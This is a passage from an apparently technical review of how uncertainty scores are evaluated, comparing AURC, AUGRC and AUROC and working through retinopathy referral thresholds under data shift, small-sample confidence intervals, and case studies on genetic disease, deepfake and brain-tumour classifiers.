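Two years later, three of the four researchers behind FD-Shifts co-wrote a paper arguing against AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) agree that a measure should reflect both accuracy and ranking, but object to how much AURC penalizes the most confident mistakes.

This happens because risk is the number of mistakes divided by the number of predictions kept. If the single most confident prediction is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100%, and that mistake still contributes a risk of 10% when the user keeps ten predictions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact weight of a mistake. In a large dataset, if a share G of all predictions are less confident than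 the mistake, its weight is −ln(1 − G). AURC is the average of these weights over all predictions, with correct predictions counting as zero.

Traub and colleagues propose a generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage is the AUGRC, in which a mistake has a weight of G.

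| Share of predictions that are less confident than the mistake | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 1.00 |

A mistake near the very top of the confidence ranking counts 13 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

AUGRC has a simple relationship with AUROC. Pick one prediction at random and use its confidence as the cut-off. Then pick a second prediction at random. AUGRC is the chance that the second one is wrong and more confident than the first. This can happen in two ways:

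- Both predictions are wrong, which has a probability of e² if e is the error rate. The second is the more confident in half of these cases, so the contribution is e²/2.
- The first is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of (1 − e)e. The wrong one is the more confident in a share 1 − AUROC of these cases.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)².

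For the ten predictions, this is 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045 = 0.085, the same area that appeared under the correction curve for PRR. With the extra mistake it is 2/24 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.100, so AUGRC also gets worse, as it should. For a fixed set of predictions, only the AUROC in the formula can vary, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank competing scores the same way.

The formula also shows the relative weight of accuracy and ranking in AUGRC. For a classifier with an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.94, losing one percentage point of accuracy cancels out a gain of about 0.02 in AUROC.

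### Does AURC really get it wrong?

A system can have a better AURC than another even if it is less accurate and has a lower AUROC. Suppose systems A and B each make ten predictions. A is wrong on its most confident prediction and its two least confident ones, and B is wrong on its fourth to seventh most confident predictions. B has the better AURC.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.6 |
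| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.200 |

Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout with the entropy score, but a worse AURC, mainly because of a few confident mistakes out of 446. The images behind such mistakes turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling errors may have decided the comparison.

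They then ranked 13 scores on six datasets by both measures, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so the differences come from the measures and not from chance. The conclusion about softmax still held, because no other score consistently beat it on AUGRC either. Dropout also remained ahead of ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

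Changed rankings don't establish which measure is right, and the invented example doesn't clearly favor AUGRC. A user who keeps only three predictions gets one mistake from system A and none from system B, while system A is better for anyone who keeps five or more. AURC averages the error rate over all coverages, so it gives a lot of weight to users who accept very few predictions. That is reasonable if people will act only on the most confident predictions. If a classifier will handle most cases, it makes little sense for the first 1% of the curve to have so much influence.

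The share-price example shows that AUGRC has the opposite weakness. It is 0.025 for Model A and 0.18 for Model B, so it also does not reflect Model B's advantage for an investor who can wait.

### Estimating AURC from a small test set

The heavy weights on the most confident predictions also make AURC harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual calculation is biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the sample grows. A prediction's weight depends on its rank in the whole population. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of that rank, and the resulting uncertainty in the weight is greatest for the most confident predictions.

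They prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n) for n predictions. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces this bound by a factor of about eight, compared with ten for an ordinary average. In experiments on image and text datasets, they split the test data into batches of 8 to 1,024 predictions and compared each batch's estimate with the AURC of the full set. The usual calculation came steadily closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. SELE, a simpler approximation that other researchers had proposed, did not, and it was usually too low.

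A confidence interval is especially useful for AURC. It also helps to check the labels of the ten most confident mistakes and then recalculate AURC, since those mistakes can determine the result.

### An accurate model with nearly useless uncertainty

Accuracy and ranking can differ sharply in language models too. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, had six open language models sort published case reports into seven diagnostic classes. They compared four existing methods for getting an answer and an uncertainty score with three of their own. The table shows averages over the six models for the four existing methods and for M-SMC, the new method with the highest AUROC.

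| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Excess AURC | Error rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.464 | 0.760 | 0.110 | 0.479 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.536 | 0.695 | 0.152 | 0.401 |
| Agreement between reworded prompts | 0.520 | 0.694 | 0.167 | 0.425 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.767 | 0.584 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
| M-SMC | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

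Among the existing methods, asking the same question repeatedly gave by far the most accurate answers but the lowest AUROC, at 0.584. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are right. Discarding the most uncertain fifth of the cases reduced the error rate only from 23.3% to 21.1%.

Yet 21.1% is about half the error rate of the other three existing methods at the same coverage, so a clinic choosing among the four would do best with this method, even though its uncertainty score is the worst. If the clinic chose by AUROC, it would pick softmax, which is wrong on 48% of the cases it keeps.

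M-SMC has the language model make up case descriptions for each possible diagnosis, then checks which most resemble the real case. Sharma and colleagues emphasize that its excess AURC is about thirty times lower than that of the existing methods. But excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as the example from Galil and colleagues shows, although Sharma and colleagues say it removes that effect. For a random score, excess AURC is −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. At M-SMC's accuracy of 0.96 this is about 0.039, so even random scores attached to its answers would have a much lower excess AURC than any of the four existing methods.

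A fairer comparison divides each method's excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random score at the same accuracy. This gives roughly 9% for M-SMC, 31% for softmax and 75% for repeated answers. M-SMC still ranks its mistakes much better, but its lead over softmax is about threefold instead of thirtyfold.

### Choosing a measure

Much of the dispute comes from using one measure for several different questions.

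| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which of several scores best ranks the mistakes of one classifier? | AUROC |
| Which system makes the fewest mistakes if experts can check a fixed share of cases? | Error rate at that coverage |
| Which system can handle the most cases at a required accuracy? | Coverage at that accuracy |
| Which system lets the fewest mistakes through, averaged over all cut-offs? | AUGRC |
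| Which system has the lowest error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all coverages? | AURC |

When the cut-off is already known, the second or third measure is better than any area, because an area includes coverages that nobody will use. The areas are mainly useful to researchers who develop methods without a particular application in mind. For them AUGRC seems the safer default, because a few wrong labels can't dominate it. It also always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

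None of these measures fully determines whether one network ranks its own mistakes better than another, which is what Galil and colleagues asked. AUROC comes closest, but one network could still have a higher AUROC because its mistakes are easier to detect. The comparison is most convincing when the two networks are about equally accurate and make mostly the same mistakes. Researchers can report how many mistakes the networks share and recalculate each AUROC on only the images that both get right or both get wrong. The correctness labels are then identical, so any remaining difference must come from the scores.

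## Eye scans referred to a doctor: setting a threshold and keeping it when the data change

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms at first. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for signs of this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that in 2018 US regulators first cleared an AI system to detect the disease on its own. In a trial with 900 people, the system flagged 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and did not flag 90.7% of the others (its specificity).

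A network that reports its uncertainty could refer the scans it is unsure about to a specialist. Researchers usually evaluate this with a discard test, in which the discarded scans represent the ones the specialist would read.

### Referral on familiar scans

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks on photographs from a competition on the website Kaggle. They tested them on 53,576 other photographs from the competition and on 1,200 from a separate collection, Messidor. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities over repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout. The AUROC in this table measures how well the network tells diseased scans from healthy ones, not how well the score detects mistakes:

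| Test scans | Counted as diseased | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | More than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) requires a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 80%. The networks met this standard after referring between 0% and 20% of the scans, depending on the network, the task and the dataset.

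Leibig and colleagues also tried choosing which scans to refer by the entropy of an ordinary prediction, made with dropout switched off. For detecting mild disease, this was worse than referring scans at random until the referral rate reached about 30%. They concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) similarly compared the same trained networks with dropout on and off. Referring half of the Kaggle scans reduced the error rate from 15.5% to 8.7% with dropout on, but only from 15.8% to 13.9% with it off. These networks were not very accurate, though, since calling every scan healthy would have given an error rate of 19.2%, the share of test scans that showed moderate or worse disease.

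*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended this work with a much larger network. Referring half of the scans reduced the error rate from 9.1% to 2.6% with dropout and from 11.4% to 4.1% with an ordinary network. Dropout was still better, but the ordinary network's confidence was clearly useful too, so the conclusion that Bayesian methods are necessary doesn't hold for every network.

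### A threshold chosen in advance

A discard test sorts a complete test set by uncertainty, so "refer 20%" always means exactly 20% of the scans. A clinic has to decide whether to refer each scan as it comes in, without seeing later ones, so it needs a threshold fixed beforehand.

In the ten-prediction example, a threshold of 0.75 refers two predictions, or 20%, to a doctor. The same threshold would refer three if a new camera raised every uncertainty score by 0.1, and only one if the camera lowered every score by 0.1. Neither the AUROC nor the discard curve would reveal either change.

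The effect can be large. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold originally refers 20% of scans, this is what happens when all the scores move by the same amount:

| Change in scores, in standard deviations | Share referred |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3% |
| −0.5 | 9% |
| 0 | 20% |
| +0.5 | 37% |
| +1 | 56% |

A doctor with time to read 200 of every 1,000 scans would get 366 of them after a rise of half a standard deviation.

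Some variation is unavoidable even if the data stay the same. If a clinic sets its threshold from 200 past scans, the true share above it will typically lie between about 14% and 26%. Several thousand scans would narrow the range a lot, and they don't need labels.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Fixing the referral rate makes sense if the doctor's time is limited. Otherwise, the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral and the doctor is always right. If a referral counts as a loss of 1 and the network's chance of being wrong about a scan is p, accepting its answer has an expected loss of 10p. Referral is therefore better when p exceeds 10%.

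The clinic can't find that point from a ranking alone. If the clinic read the ten example scores as probabilities of error, it would refer the nine scans that score above 0.10. If it halved all the scores first, it would refer only seven, although the ranking would be the same. To apply the rule, the clinic needs either calibrated probabilities or labelled scans.

With labelled scans, the clinic can add up the costs at each possible cut-off. In the example, referring the six most uncertain predictions costs 6 and leaves no mistakes. Referring three costs 13, which is 3 for the referrals and 10 for the remaining mistake, and referring none costs 30. Referring six is therefore the cheapest choice. A real clinic would need far more than ten labels to find a cut-off it could trust.

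Doctors also make mistakes. If the doctor's chance of being wrong about the same scan is q, a referral costs 1 + 10q, and the rule becomes

refer if p − q > 0.10.

If the doctor is wrong about 5% of such scans, the network's chance of error has to exceed 15% for a referral to be worthwhile. The most uncertain scans may not be the best ones to refer. On a badly blurred photograph, the network might have a 30% chance of error and the doctor 25%, so a referral would reduce the chance of error by only 5 percentage points, which isn't enough to justify it. Referring a clearer scan where the chances are 16% and 2% would be worthwhile, because the reduction is 14 points.

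Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm, which changes the rule again. Suppose a missed case is 50 times as bad as a referral and a false alarm is twice as bad. The clinic should then refer a scan the network calls healthy if the chance of disease exceeds 2%. It should refer a scan the network calls diseased only if the chance that the eye is healthy exceeds 50%, which never happens if the network gives whichever verdict is more likely. In effect, the clinic would only be lowering the probability of disease at which it stops trusting a "healthy" verdict.

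*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) compares lowering the decision threshold with referring uncertain scans. The study trained only new final layers for RETFound, a large network already trained on retinal photographs. One of these layers uses a method called SNGP, which accounts for how far an input is from the training data. With this layer, the model missed three of 154 diseased eyes on 366 scans from APTOS, a dataset collected in India.

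Both approaches reduced the missed cases to zero. Lowering the decision threshold produced 67 false alarms, so the network flagged 221 people in all. Referring the most uncertain 20% sent 73 scans to a doctor, and judging from the published rates, the network flagged 143 of the rest. That makes 216 people in total, almost as many as with the lower threshold.

Mardhani emphasizes that selective referral keeps specificity high on the accepted scans, but whether it reduces specialist appointments depends on what "referral" means. If all 216 people need an appointment with a specialist, the gain is negligible. If a doctor can settle the 73 uncertain cases by looking at the photographs, only about 25 of those people need an appointment, for a total of 168 instead of 221. *Beyond the Model* sensibly compares strategies by holding them all to the same sensitivity and counting the unnecessary referrals.

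The zero itself is also uncertain. The network accepted only 129 diseased scans, so a true miss rate of 2% would not be surprising.

### Scans from another country

Filos et al. and Band et al. both tested networks trained on the Kaggle photographs, which come from the United States, on the APTOS scans, which come from India and involve different patients and equipment. The table gives the error rates before and after referring the most uncertain half of the scans. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows the share of all mistakes on the Indian scans that were in the referred half. Random referral would give 50%.

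| Study and method | US scans | Indian scans | Indian mistakes referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filos, ordinary network | 15.8% → 13.9% | 23.5% → 22.5% | 52% |
| Filos, dropout | 15.5% → 8.7% | 21.4% → 15.9% | 63% |
| Band, ordinary network | 11.4% → 4.1% | 13.8% → 12.4% | 55% |
| Band, dropout | 9.1% → 2.6% | 13.2% → 11.9% | 55% |
| Band, ensemble of three | 9.7% → 2.8% | 12.5% → 7.6% | 70% |
| Band, Bayesian network | 14.3% → 5.5% | 15.9% → 7.9% | 75% |

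In Band and colleagues' study, referring the half of the scans with the highest dropout uncertainty caught 86% of the mistakes on US scans but only 55% on Indian ones. The Bayesian network had the highest error rate of the four methods on US scans, but its uncertainty score worsened least on Indian scans. A clinic that chose its method using the US scans would have picked dropout, which in India caught only slightly more mistakes than referring half the scans at random would.

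When Band and colleagues referred 70% of the Indian scans, the ordinary network's error rate on the rest was 14.6%, higher than with no referral. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the network was clearly not more accurate on the scans it was most confident about.

The usual measure of diagnostic performance, AUROC for detecting disease without referral, didn't reveal the problem. It was higher on the Indian scans than on the US ones for every method, and rose from 87.4% to 92.2% for the ordinary network. But after that network referred 70% of the Indian scans, its AUROC on the rest was only 55.4%. Band and colleagues attribute such falls to networks having to refer scans they were both certain and right about when referral rates are high. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the error rate didn't fall either. The network may have classified almost all the remaining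 scans as healthy. Any diseased eyes among them would then be confident misses, with predicted probabilities much like those of the healthy eyes, so the AUROC would be close to 50%.

These results still come from sorting the Indian scans after the fact. Band and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty scores could be used to tell Indian scans from US ones. With dropout, the network was more uncertain about a random Indian scan than a random US scan only 37.6% of the time. If the two sets of scores can be rescaled into normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that refers 20% of US scans would refer only about 10% of Indian ones, even though the network made more mistakes on the Indian scans.

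Leibig and colleagues also found lower average uncertainty on their second dataset, Messidor. The lower uncertainty was appropriate because their networks did better on Messidor than on the Kaggle scans. A falling referral rate can therefore mean either that the scans are easier or that the network is failing to detect new problems.

### More severe disease

Band and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on scans with at most moderate disease could recognize severe cases. The dropout network missed 13.6% of them, but after it referred half to a doctor, it missed only 0.5% of the rest. The ordinary network's miss rate fell from 25.6% to 6.8%. Uncertainty probably worked better here because severe disease often looks like a stronger version of the moderate disease the networks had seen. It was not reliable for every method, since one type of Bayesian network still missed 41% of the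 severe cases after referring half.

The good result for dropout also depends on referring half of the severe cases. The network was usually less uncertain about severe cases than about ordinary scans. Under the same assumption about the scores as before, a threshold that refers 20% of ordinary scans would refer only about 8% of severe ones. Even if the network had misclassified all of those referred severe cases, it would miss more than 5% of the severe cases.

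### Why the curve flattens

A discard curve that falls on familiar data can flatten or rise on scans from a new camera or group of patients, because the network may make confident mistakes on them.

A hypothetical clinic can illustrate how different changes in the data affect the curve and the threshold. Of its first 1,000 scans, 200 have uncertainty scores above the threshold. These scans are harder, with an error rate of 30%, compared with 5% for the other 800. The data then change in one of three ways: half of the scans are now of the harder kind, the uncertainty scores rise until half are above the threshold although the scans are no harder, or the error rate below the threshold rises to 35%.

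| What changed | Error with no referral | Share above old threshold | Error below old threshold | Error after resetting threshold to refer 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| More hard scans | 17.5% | 50% | 5% | 14.4% |
| Higher scores only | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| New confident mistakes | 34% | 20% | 35% | 35% |

If there are more hard scans, the clinic should keep its threshold and find more doctors, because resetting the threshold would almost triple the error rate among accepted scans. If only the uncertainty scores rose, it should reset the threshold, because the extra referrals achieve nothing. In the last case, the discard curve rises and no uncertainty threshold will help.

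The clinic can't tell from the scores alone which change has happened. Half of the scans are above the threshold in both the second and third rows. In the last row, the share is still 20%, so everything looks normal. Someone has to check the answers to tell these cases apart.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied such changes more broadly in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using images, text and online advertisements. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on data like the training data but did much worse under strong shifts, so probabilities that satisfy the 10% rule at one hospital may not satisfy it at the next. Ensembles generally performed best under these shifts, and an ensemble of five networks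 gave most of the benefit.

### Results from 2026

Newer networks have not solved the problem. Mardhani took a final layer that had missed no diseased eyes among the APTOS scans it did not refer, and tested it without retraining on DDR, another retinopathy dataset. It missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Referring the most uncertain 20% of scans caught only 16% of those missed cases, leaving 519, whereas random referral would be expected to catch about 20%. A different final layer, trained on DDR, missed 129 cases, and referring 20% of scans caught 44% of them. The two layers use different methods, so training data may not explain the whole gap. Mardhani concludes that researchers should test such systems on a second dataset before calling them trustworthy.

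Retinopathy can be difficult even without a deliberate change of dataset. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) collected more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets, covering retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. They looked for the largest share of scans that a network could handle with an error rate of 5%. The best method reached 60.8% for glaucoma, but no method exceeded 6.0% for retinopathy.

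That is far worse than in Band and colleagues' study, where dropout had an error rate of 2.6% on half of the US scans. Jebeli and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network and combined datasets that may have graded the disease differently, so their result doesn't set a limit on what AI can do with retinopathy scans. It does show that a clinic can learn little about another setting from one study's referral rate.

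They also found that the highest softmax probability had a better AURC than the spread of an ensemble's predictions for all three diseases and all three networks tested. The ensemble members shared every layer except the last, so they probably disagreed less than fully separate networks would. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Leibig and colleagues' view that ordinary confidence scores are not good enough for referral.

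### Using labelled scans to set the cut-off

Jebeli and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as an additional safeguard. It replaces a single verdict with a set of possible verdicts and uses labelled scans to decide how large the sets must be. A simple version works like this:

1. For each labelled scan, calculate one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct verdict.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these numbers don't exceed.
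3. For a new scan, keep every verdict for which one minus its probability is no higher than that value.

If the new scans come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct verdict about 90% of the time, even if the network's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A clinic could refer every scan whose set contains both "healthy" and "diseased". In Jebeli and colleagues' tests, the sets contained the correct verdict for 86% to 95% of scans when the target was 90%.

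The target applies to all scans, including those referred to a doctor, so the verdicts the clinic accepts can be wrong more often than the target allows. Suppose 30% of scans get both verdicts. Those sets always include the correct one, so all the mistakes fall among the other 70%. If 10% of all sets are wrong, the error rate on the accepted scans is 10/70, or about 14%. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically measure how large the sets were, so their results don't show how many scans a doctor would have to read.

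They also drew the labelled scans at random from the same collection as the test scans. A new camera breaks the assumption behind conformal prediction, just as it can invalidate a fixed threshold, and the clinic then needs new labels. Doctors already label the referred scans, but those labels don't show how often the model is wrong on the scans it accepts. The clinic therefore also needs a doctor to read a random sample of the accepted scans. If 10 of 200 turn out to be wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a rise to 35%, but not a rise from 5% to 7%.

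## Tumours, deepfakes and genetic disease: scores that rest on few or easy errors

A test of an uncertainty score depends mainly on the mistakes the model makes on the test set. An accurate model makes few, so even a fairly large test set may provide little evidence. The mistakes may also be unusually easy to detect, or easy to distinguish only from the correct predictions the researchers chose to include.

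### Ten errors among 150 patients

In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) trained a small network to sort patient records into five groups using twelve features, such as haemoglobin level. The groups probably correspond to conditions such as sickle-cell disease and cystic fibrosis. The 1,000 records come from a public collection, and the researchers could not establish whether the patients are real. Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the probabilities averaged over 100 dropout runs.

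The network misclassified 10 of the 150 test records. Keerthana and Hussain divided the records into thirds by uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Middle | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| High | 50 | 6 | 12% |

They emphasize that the error rate doubled from the low to the high group, and that the high group contained 60% of the errors instead of the 33% expected by chance. But chance alone could easily produce such figures. If each error has a one-in-three chance of being in the high group, the probability that at least six of the ten are there is

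Σ C(10, k) (1/3)ᵏ (2/3)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.077,

where k runs from 6 to 10 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of ten. This is a slight overestimate, because the high group has only 50 places. The exact figure is 0.070, so a random score would do this well about one time in fourteen. The doubling is even weaker evidence. If nine errors fell at random into two groups of 50, a given group would get six or more about a quarter of the time.

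The middle group had the fewest errors, which Keerthana and Hussain attribute to this particular test set. That is plausible, but the test set could also explain the many errors in the high group.

The paper also reports an AURC of 0.0662, which it describes as lower than random rejection would give. A random score has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.0667 here. With only ten errors, the AURC of a random score typically varies by about 0.02 from one random order to another, so a difference of 0.0005 is not evidence of an improvement over random rejection. The AURC is probably this high because some of the three errors in the low group were among the most confident predictions, where errors raise AURC most.

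The study doesn't report an AUROC for detecting errors, but the table shows that it must lie between 0.45 and 0.77, depending on how the cases are ordered within each group. If the errors are spread evenly within the groups, the AUROC is about 0.61.

Keerthana and Hussain also used cross-validation to compare their network with other methods. Five networks each train on four fifths of the records and make predictions for the rest, so every record is a test case once. This made more errors available for testing the uncertainty score, 57 in all, at an accuracy of 94.3%.

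In another experiment, they added random noise to the test records. With the strongest noise, the network got 61 of the 150 wrong and became less certain, with average entropy rising from 0.52 to 0.84 (measured with natural logarithms). They did not report whether the 61 misclassified records had higher entropy than the other 89, which a doctor would need to know when choosing records to recheck.

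### The margin of error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. If A is the AUROC, w the number of wrong predictions and r the number of right ones, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr),

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random wrong predictions are both more uncertain than one random right one. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random wrong prediction is more uncertain than two random right ones. The formula includes these terms because the pairs used to calculate an AUROC share predictions. Ten wrong and 140 right predictions form 1,400 pairs, but each wrong prediction appears in 140 of them, so one unusual error affects a tenth of the pairs.

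For an AUROC of 0.75 with 10 wrong and 140 right predictions, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, which gives a standard error of 0.091. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.93, which is excellent.

| Wrong | Right | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 0.091 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
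| 10 | 14,000 | 0.090 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 57 | 943 | 0.038 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 0.029 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

If a model makes only ten errors, a hundred times as many correct predictions would barely make the AUROC more precise. Researchers should therefore report the number of errors next to every AUROC, because the size of the test set is a poor guide to its precision.

The formula fails for very small sets and for AUROCs close to 1. For the ten predictions from the earlier example, with three errors and an AUROC of 0.81, it gives an interval from 0.47 to 1.15, although an AUROC can't exceed 1.

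The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula:

1. Draw as many predictions from the test set as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the AUROC of this new set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same procedure works for AUPRC, AURC or any other measure, and the interval never includes impossible values. But the bootstrap can only reuse the errors in the test set. If all the wrong predictions there are more uncertain than all the right ones, the same is true in every resample. The AUROC interval then runs from 1 to 1, which suggests the estimate is exact even if the test set contained only three errors.

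### A perfect AUROC for deepfakes

Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an AUROC of 1.00. The study trained two networks to tell real political photographs from AI-generated ones and tested them on 600 images. Both networks made 20 dropout runs per image. The smaller one, ResNet-18, made 44 errors and the larger one, EfficientNet-B4, made 21. These were the AUROCs for detecting the errors:

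| Uncertainty score | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 1.0000 | 0.9923 |
| Variance over the dropout runs | 0.9995 | 0.9971 |
| Variance over an ensemble of five | 0.9892 | 0.8842 |

An AUROC of 1.0000 for entropy means that EfficientNet-B4's 21 least confident answers were all wrong and the other 579 were all right. This is very strange, since guessing would get about half of those 21 right. Reversing those 21 answers would have given 100% accuracy on this test set.

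The result doesn't appear to be a misprint, because it is consistent with the published AUROC of 0.9988 for telling fakes from real images. The network classified 9 real images as fake and 12 fake images as real. If the ranking is otherwise perfect, the only misordered pairs of a real and a fake image are the 9 × 12 = 108 that combine a misclassified real image with a misclassified fake one. There are 90,000 pairs in total, so the AUROC would be 1 − 108/90,000 = 0.9988, exactly as reported.

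Such a clean separation is unlikely to recur with new images. Even if a threshold fixed in advance catches 21 out of 21 errors, it could still miss up to 13% of errors in the long run.

The test images were also similar to the training images because Gardoș divided the collection at random, so the same politicians and image generators appear in both sets. EfficientNet-B4's accuracy with dropout fell from 96.5% to 89.5% on images from unfamiliar generators. The study reports calibration for those images but not how well uncertainty detected the errors, although a moderator would most need a warning there.

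### Comparing predictions of similar confidence

A variance score can have a high AUROC just because the variance tends to be high when the predicted probability is close to 50%. The probability alone would then detect the errors equally well, and the dropout runs would add nothing.

Suppose a network makes 900 predictions with 99% confidence, of which 9 are wrong, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 40 are wrong. A second uncertainty score is always higher for the less confident group but random within each group. Its AUROC over all 1,000 predictions is 0.88, yet it doesn't indicate which of two predictions with the same confidence is more likely to be wrong.

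To check for this, Gardoș grouped images by the average predicted probability that they were fake. Within each group, the study compared the error rate of the half with the higher variance with that of the other half. The table shows the difference in percentage points, with 95% bootstrap intervals:

| Predicted probability | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.3) |
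| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.5) |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.8) |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3.0 (1.4 to 4.6) | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) |

The difference was clear only in the most confident group. Comparing the highest-variance fifth with the lowest-variance fifth raised the difference to 4.0 points for EfficientNet-B4 and 3.3 for ResNet-18. Gardoș concludes that variance is useful mainly for choosing which confident predictions to check, and that at lower confidence it mostly repeats what the probability already shows.

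This is a sensible test, similar to the one Kalita and Singh used to show that their consistency score added little to softmax, but the evidence here is weak. All four groups contain only images that the network classified as fake, so the only possible errors are real images classified as fake. There were just 9 of these for EfficientNet-B4 and 25 for ResNet-18.

The published differences are also too small for a test set of this size. One extra error among 100 images changes the error rate by a percentage point, so a difference of 0.3 points requires nearly 300 images in each half of a group. A single group would then contain almost the entire test set, leaving too few images for the other three.

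The results for EfficientNet-B4 also conflict with its AUROC of 1.00. If every wrong answer is less confident than every correct one, at most one of the four groups can contain both kinds. In the others, the answers are all correct or all wrong, so the difference must be zero. The two results may come from different dropout runs, since the study elsewhere reports 11 errors for the same setting, not 21. Either way, someone needs to repeat the test with several hundred errors before relying on the conclusion.

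### Four measures for brain tumours

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, studied a network that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on brain scans. At the same time, it predicts each tumour's grade (2 to 4), whether it has a mutation in the IDH genes, and whether it has lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 (a co-deletion). They trained the network on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from other collections, although some test cases lacked labels for some features.

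The study compared Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs, an ensemble of five networks, and an ensemble whose members also use dropout. The uncertainty score was again the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For outlining, the researchers averaged the entropy over the predicted tumour and counted an outline as wrong if its Dice score was 0.70 or lower. The Dice score measures overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. In the table, the AUPRC is calculated with errors as positives, and "lift" is the AUPRC divided by the error rate, which is its chance level.

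| Task | Method | Error rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | Dropout | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 2.37 | 0.10 |
| IDH mutation | Ensemble | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.15 | 0.10 |
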